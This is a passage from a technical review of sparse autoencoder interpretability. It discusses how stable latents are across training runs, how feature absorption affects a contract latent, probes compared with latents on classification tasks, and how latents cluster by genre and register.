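Paulo and Belrose describe a token-in-context latent that is relevant to genre. In one SAE, it fires on "the" and other common words in disclaimers, licences and court documents, and its label predicted its activations well (detection score 0.91). Its closest match in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.27 and fires on punctuation and short linking words. They chose the example to show that a readable latent can be missing from a second run, so it doesn't show how often this happens to legal latents. The second SAE may also represent legal text with several latents, none of which resembles this one.

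Rare latents were the least likely to recur, which is a concern for unusual genres, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the suite started from the same seed. If a similar slang latent appears at several layers of Gemma Scope, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

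Jedryszek and Crook's penalty increased the shared fraction more than tenfold, largely by removing latents. At one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed alive, and a latent for sonnets could easily be among the 90% that died. If 35% of the surviving latents were shared, that is about 600, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents may have only about doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this.

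The penalty also raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0%. Both rates include only latents for which a language model produced a valid explanation. This excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled with the penalty and none of those sampled without it. Counting all 115 as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that stability would not be enough to show that a latent belongs to the model's computation. They cite Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers received interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. A random model still encodes the identity of each token, so a latent for double colons or the word "potential" could have an accurate label even if the model had learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose matching latents across seeds, paraphrases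 and languages, then checking whether matched latents have the same effect when edited. For informal register, this would mean repeating the search in several SAEs and comparing how steering changes the text.

### Absorption in a genre latent

Absorption can also leave gaps in a latent, making it look less general than the property it represents. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the SAE has a separate latent for that word.

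The table shows how absorption could affect a latent for contracts. The activations are invented, and the directions for contracts and for the word "indemnify" are perpendicular.

| Latent | The | tenant | shall | indemnify | the | landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, without absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Indemnify", without absorption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contracts, with absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
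| "Indemnify", with absorption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without absorption, a latent for the word and a latent for contracts are both active at "indemnify", and together they add 2 units of L1 penalty. If "indemnify" occurs almost only in contracts, the SAE can turn the word latent's decoder direction halfway towards the contract direction. The word latent alone then reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.4. A general latent for "the" can't reduce the penalty this way, because "the" also occurs in stories and recipes.

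The contract latent therefore does not activate on the words most typical of contracts. The passages that activate it most strongly may contain little legal vocabulary, which could mislead whoever labels it. Replacing "indemnify" with "compensate" would activate the latent, so a paraphrase test might make it seem to track wording. Ablating the latent would leave the contract signal at "indemnify" in place. Taking its maximum activation over a text would hide these gaps, while counting how often it activates would understate how much of the text is a contract.

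*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption on first letters, where every word has a definite right answer. The researchers trained probes that could use only $k$ latents from Gemma Scope and recorded how F1 changed as $k$ increased. A second latent clearly improved F1 for the letter L, a sign that the SAE had split that property across latents, but made little difference for N. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so the large dictionaries most likely to contain a latent for a rare genre are also more likely to have that latent fail to fire on some text in the genre.

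Text has no definitive genre labels, but a researcher could look for absorption by training a probe to detect contracts from the raw activations. The researcher would then examine tokens where the probe confidently detects a contract but the contract latent is inactive. If the latents active on those tokens have decoder directions that overlap with the probe's direction, absorption is a likely cause.

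### Information that the latents lose

Latents can't hold more information than the residual vector, but they could make that information easier to use, particularly when training examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers trained five kinds of probe on the raw activations and a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. As a practitioner would, they picked the best method for each task on validation data, then measured it on test data. Adding the latent probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score under ordinary conditions and gave no consistent benefit with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, latent probes did no better than raw-activation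 probes when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

The main tests used only the last token of each text, but Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a pooled comparison on 60 of the tasks. Taking each latent's maximum over the text raised the share of tasks on which latents beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. But those baselines still saw only the last token, so the team also pooled the raw activations, with a probe that computes

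$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ reads the property from each token. With this baseline included, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The study that found binarised latents better than a probe had also compared pooled latents with a last-token baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters, but that attributing the whole disagreement to it would require matching the models, data and classifiers.

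Two of the tasks show how latents can fail on style and language. In the first, a latent separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.82. The latent fires mainly on punctuation, and the machine texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts ended in a space more often. A probe on the raw activations had learned the same shortcut. In the second, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

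Latents did better in one case, on a well-known collection of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seems to fire on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than either kind of full probe, perhaps because it had less freedom to learn the labeling errors. The vote may be wrong for some sentences, since human raters in the original study disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

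Reconstruction error is one reason latents may lose information about style. Suppose casual tokens lie at −1 and formal tokens at +1 along some direction, and the residual vector has a total variance of 100. Register then accounts for 1% of the variance, so an SAE could discard it and still explain 99%. A probe on the raw vector could nevertheless separate the two registers perfectly if little else varied along that direction.

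Variance explained can also miss changes that affect the model's predictions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for the Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active latents per token. Variance explained was similar at both targets, but the model's predictions were generally better at 160.

Scores based on the model's predictions can also be misleading. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 SAE recovered 98% of the loss, relative to a baseline that replaces the layer's vector with zeros. That replacement greatly increases the loss, so the missing 2% can still be substantial. If the replacement raised the loss by 10 nats, for example, the missing 2% would be 0.2 nats, enough to increase perplexity by 22%.

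A more direct test for a genre is to train a probe on the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$. If the probe can identify sonnets, the SAE has left out something about sonnets, whatever its average score.

For a property that researchers can already name, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe, or with a direction taken directly from the activations if the aim is to steer. They cite a benchmark on controlling a model's output language, in which a difference in means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 in SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. They consider SAEs most worthwhile when a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained latents helps with discovery or with comparison across many questions.

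### How latents are arranged

A group of latents might represent a kind of text even if no single latent does. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using the 16,000 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They asked whether latents active in the same documents also have similar decoder directions.

They passed 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which latents fired in each block. Two latents count as occurring together if both fire anywhere in a block, even on different tokens. This makes the method better suited to genre than one that compares latents token by token. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient:

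$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of blocks in which each of the two latents fires, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both fire. If two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks and both fire in 60, $\phi$ is 0.56. If both fire in 10, the number expected by chance, $\phi$ is 0.

Li and colleagues then divided the latents into groups they call lobes, without using decoder directions. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. This split resembles the contrast between involved and informational text on Biber's first dimension. It could also reflect layout, since chats and proceedings tend to name the speaker before each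 turn.

The lobes also occupied different regions of the residual stream. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways:

1. They grouped the latents again, this time by decoder direction, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly shuffled groups.
2. They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

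These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship. With 16,000 points, even a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because feature splitting alone would produce latents with similar directions that activate in the same documents.

Li and colleagues do not explain why the lobes form. One possibility is that every token in a document carries a weak signal of what kind of text it is in, and latents that fire mostly in such documents pick up a little of that signal in their decoder directions. Suppose each code latent's decoder direction is a unit vector with a component of 0.3 along a common "code" direction and is otherwise random. Two such latents would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, whereas the typical magnitude for random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions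 is only about 0.02. The model could then represent a kind of text with a single direction that the SAE spreads over thousands of latents.

A consistent direction for formality should also produce parallelograms, because the step from a casual message about trains to a formal one would be parallel to the same step for a message about dinner. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms among SAE latents, using word pairs such as man and woman or king and queen, and found mostly noise. In the model's own activations at an early layer, the parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers removed directions unrelated to meaning, including one that tracked word length. A search for a formality direction would need to remove length too, since formal words are often longer.

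In a second experiment, Blackwell fine-tuned the same base model on 1,200 synthetic advertisements in 12 styles, including legal boilerplate, Southern hospitality and whimsical copy for children. Blackwell then clustered the latents that both models used by style. They did not divide into 12 groups. With five clusters, one was most active on warm, narrative styles, another on formal, structured ones, and a third on playful ones. Copy for technology start-ups fell into the same cluster as copy for children, which Blackwell attributes to the short declarative sentences and direct address in both.

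The clusters are barely separated by the usual measure, with a silhouette score of 0.061, so they are weak evidence about register. The 81 latents found only in the fine-tuned model formed much cleaner clusters, with a score of 0.439, and one group of eight fired on all 100 pieces of children's copy. But Blackwell's SAE had 12,000 latents and only 2,400 training vectors, or one vector for every five latents, whereas Leask and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-2 had about 3,000 training tokens for each latent. The cleaner clusters may therefore reflect phrases that recur in the synthetic advertisements. A larger collection of advertisements by human copywriters could help test this.
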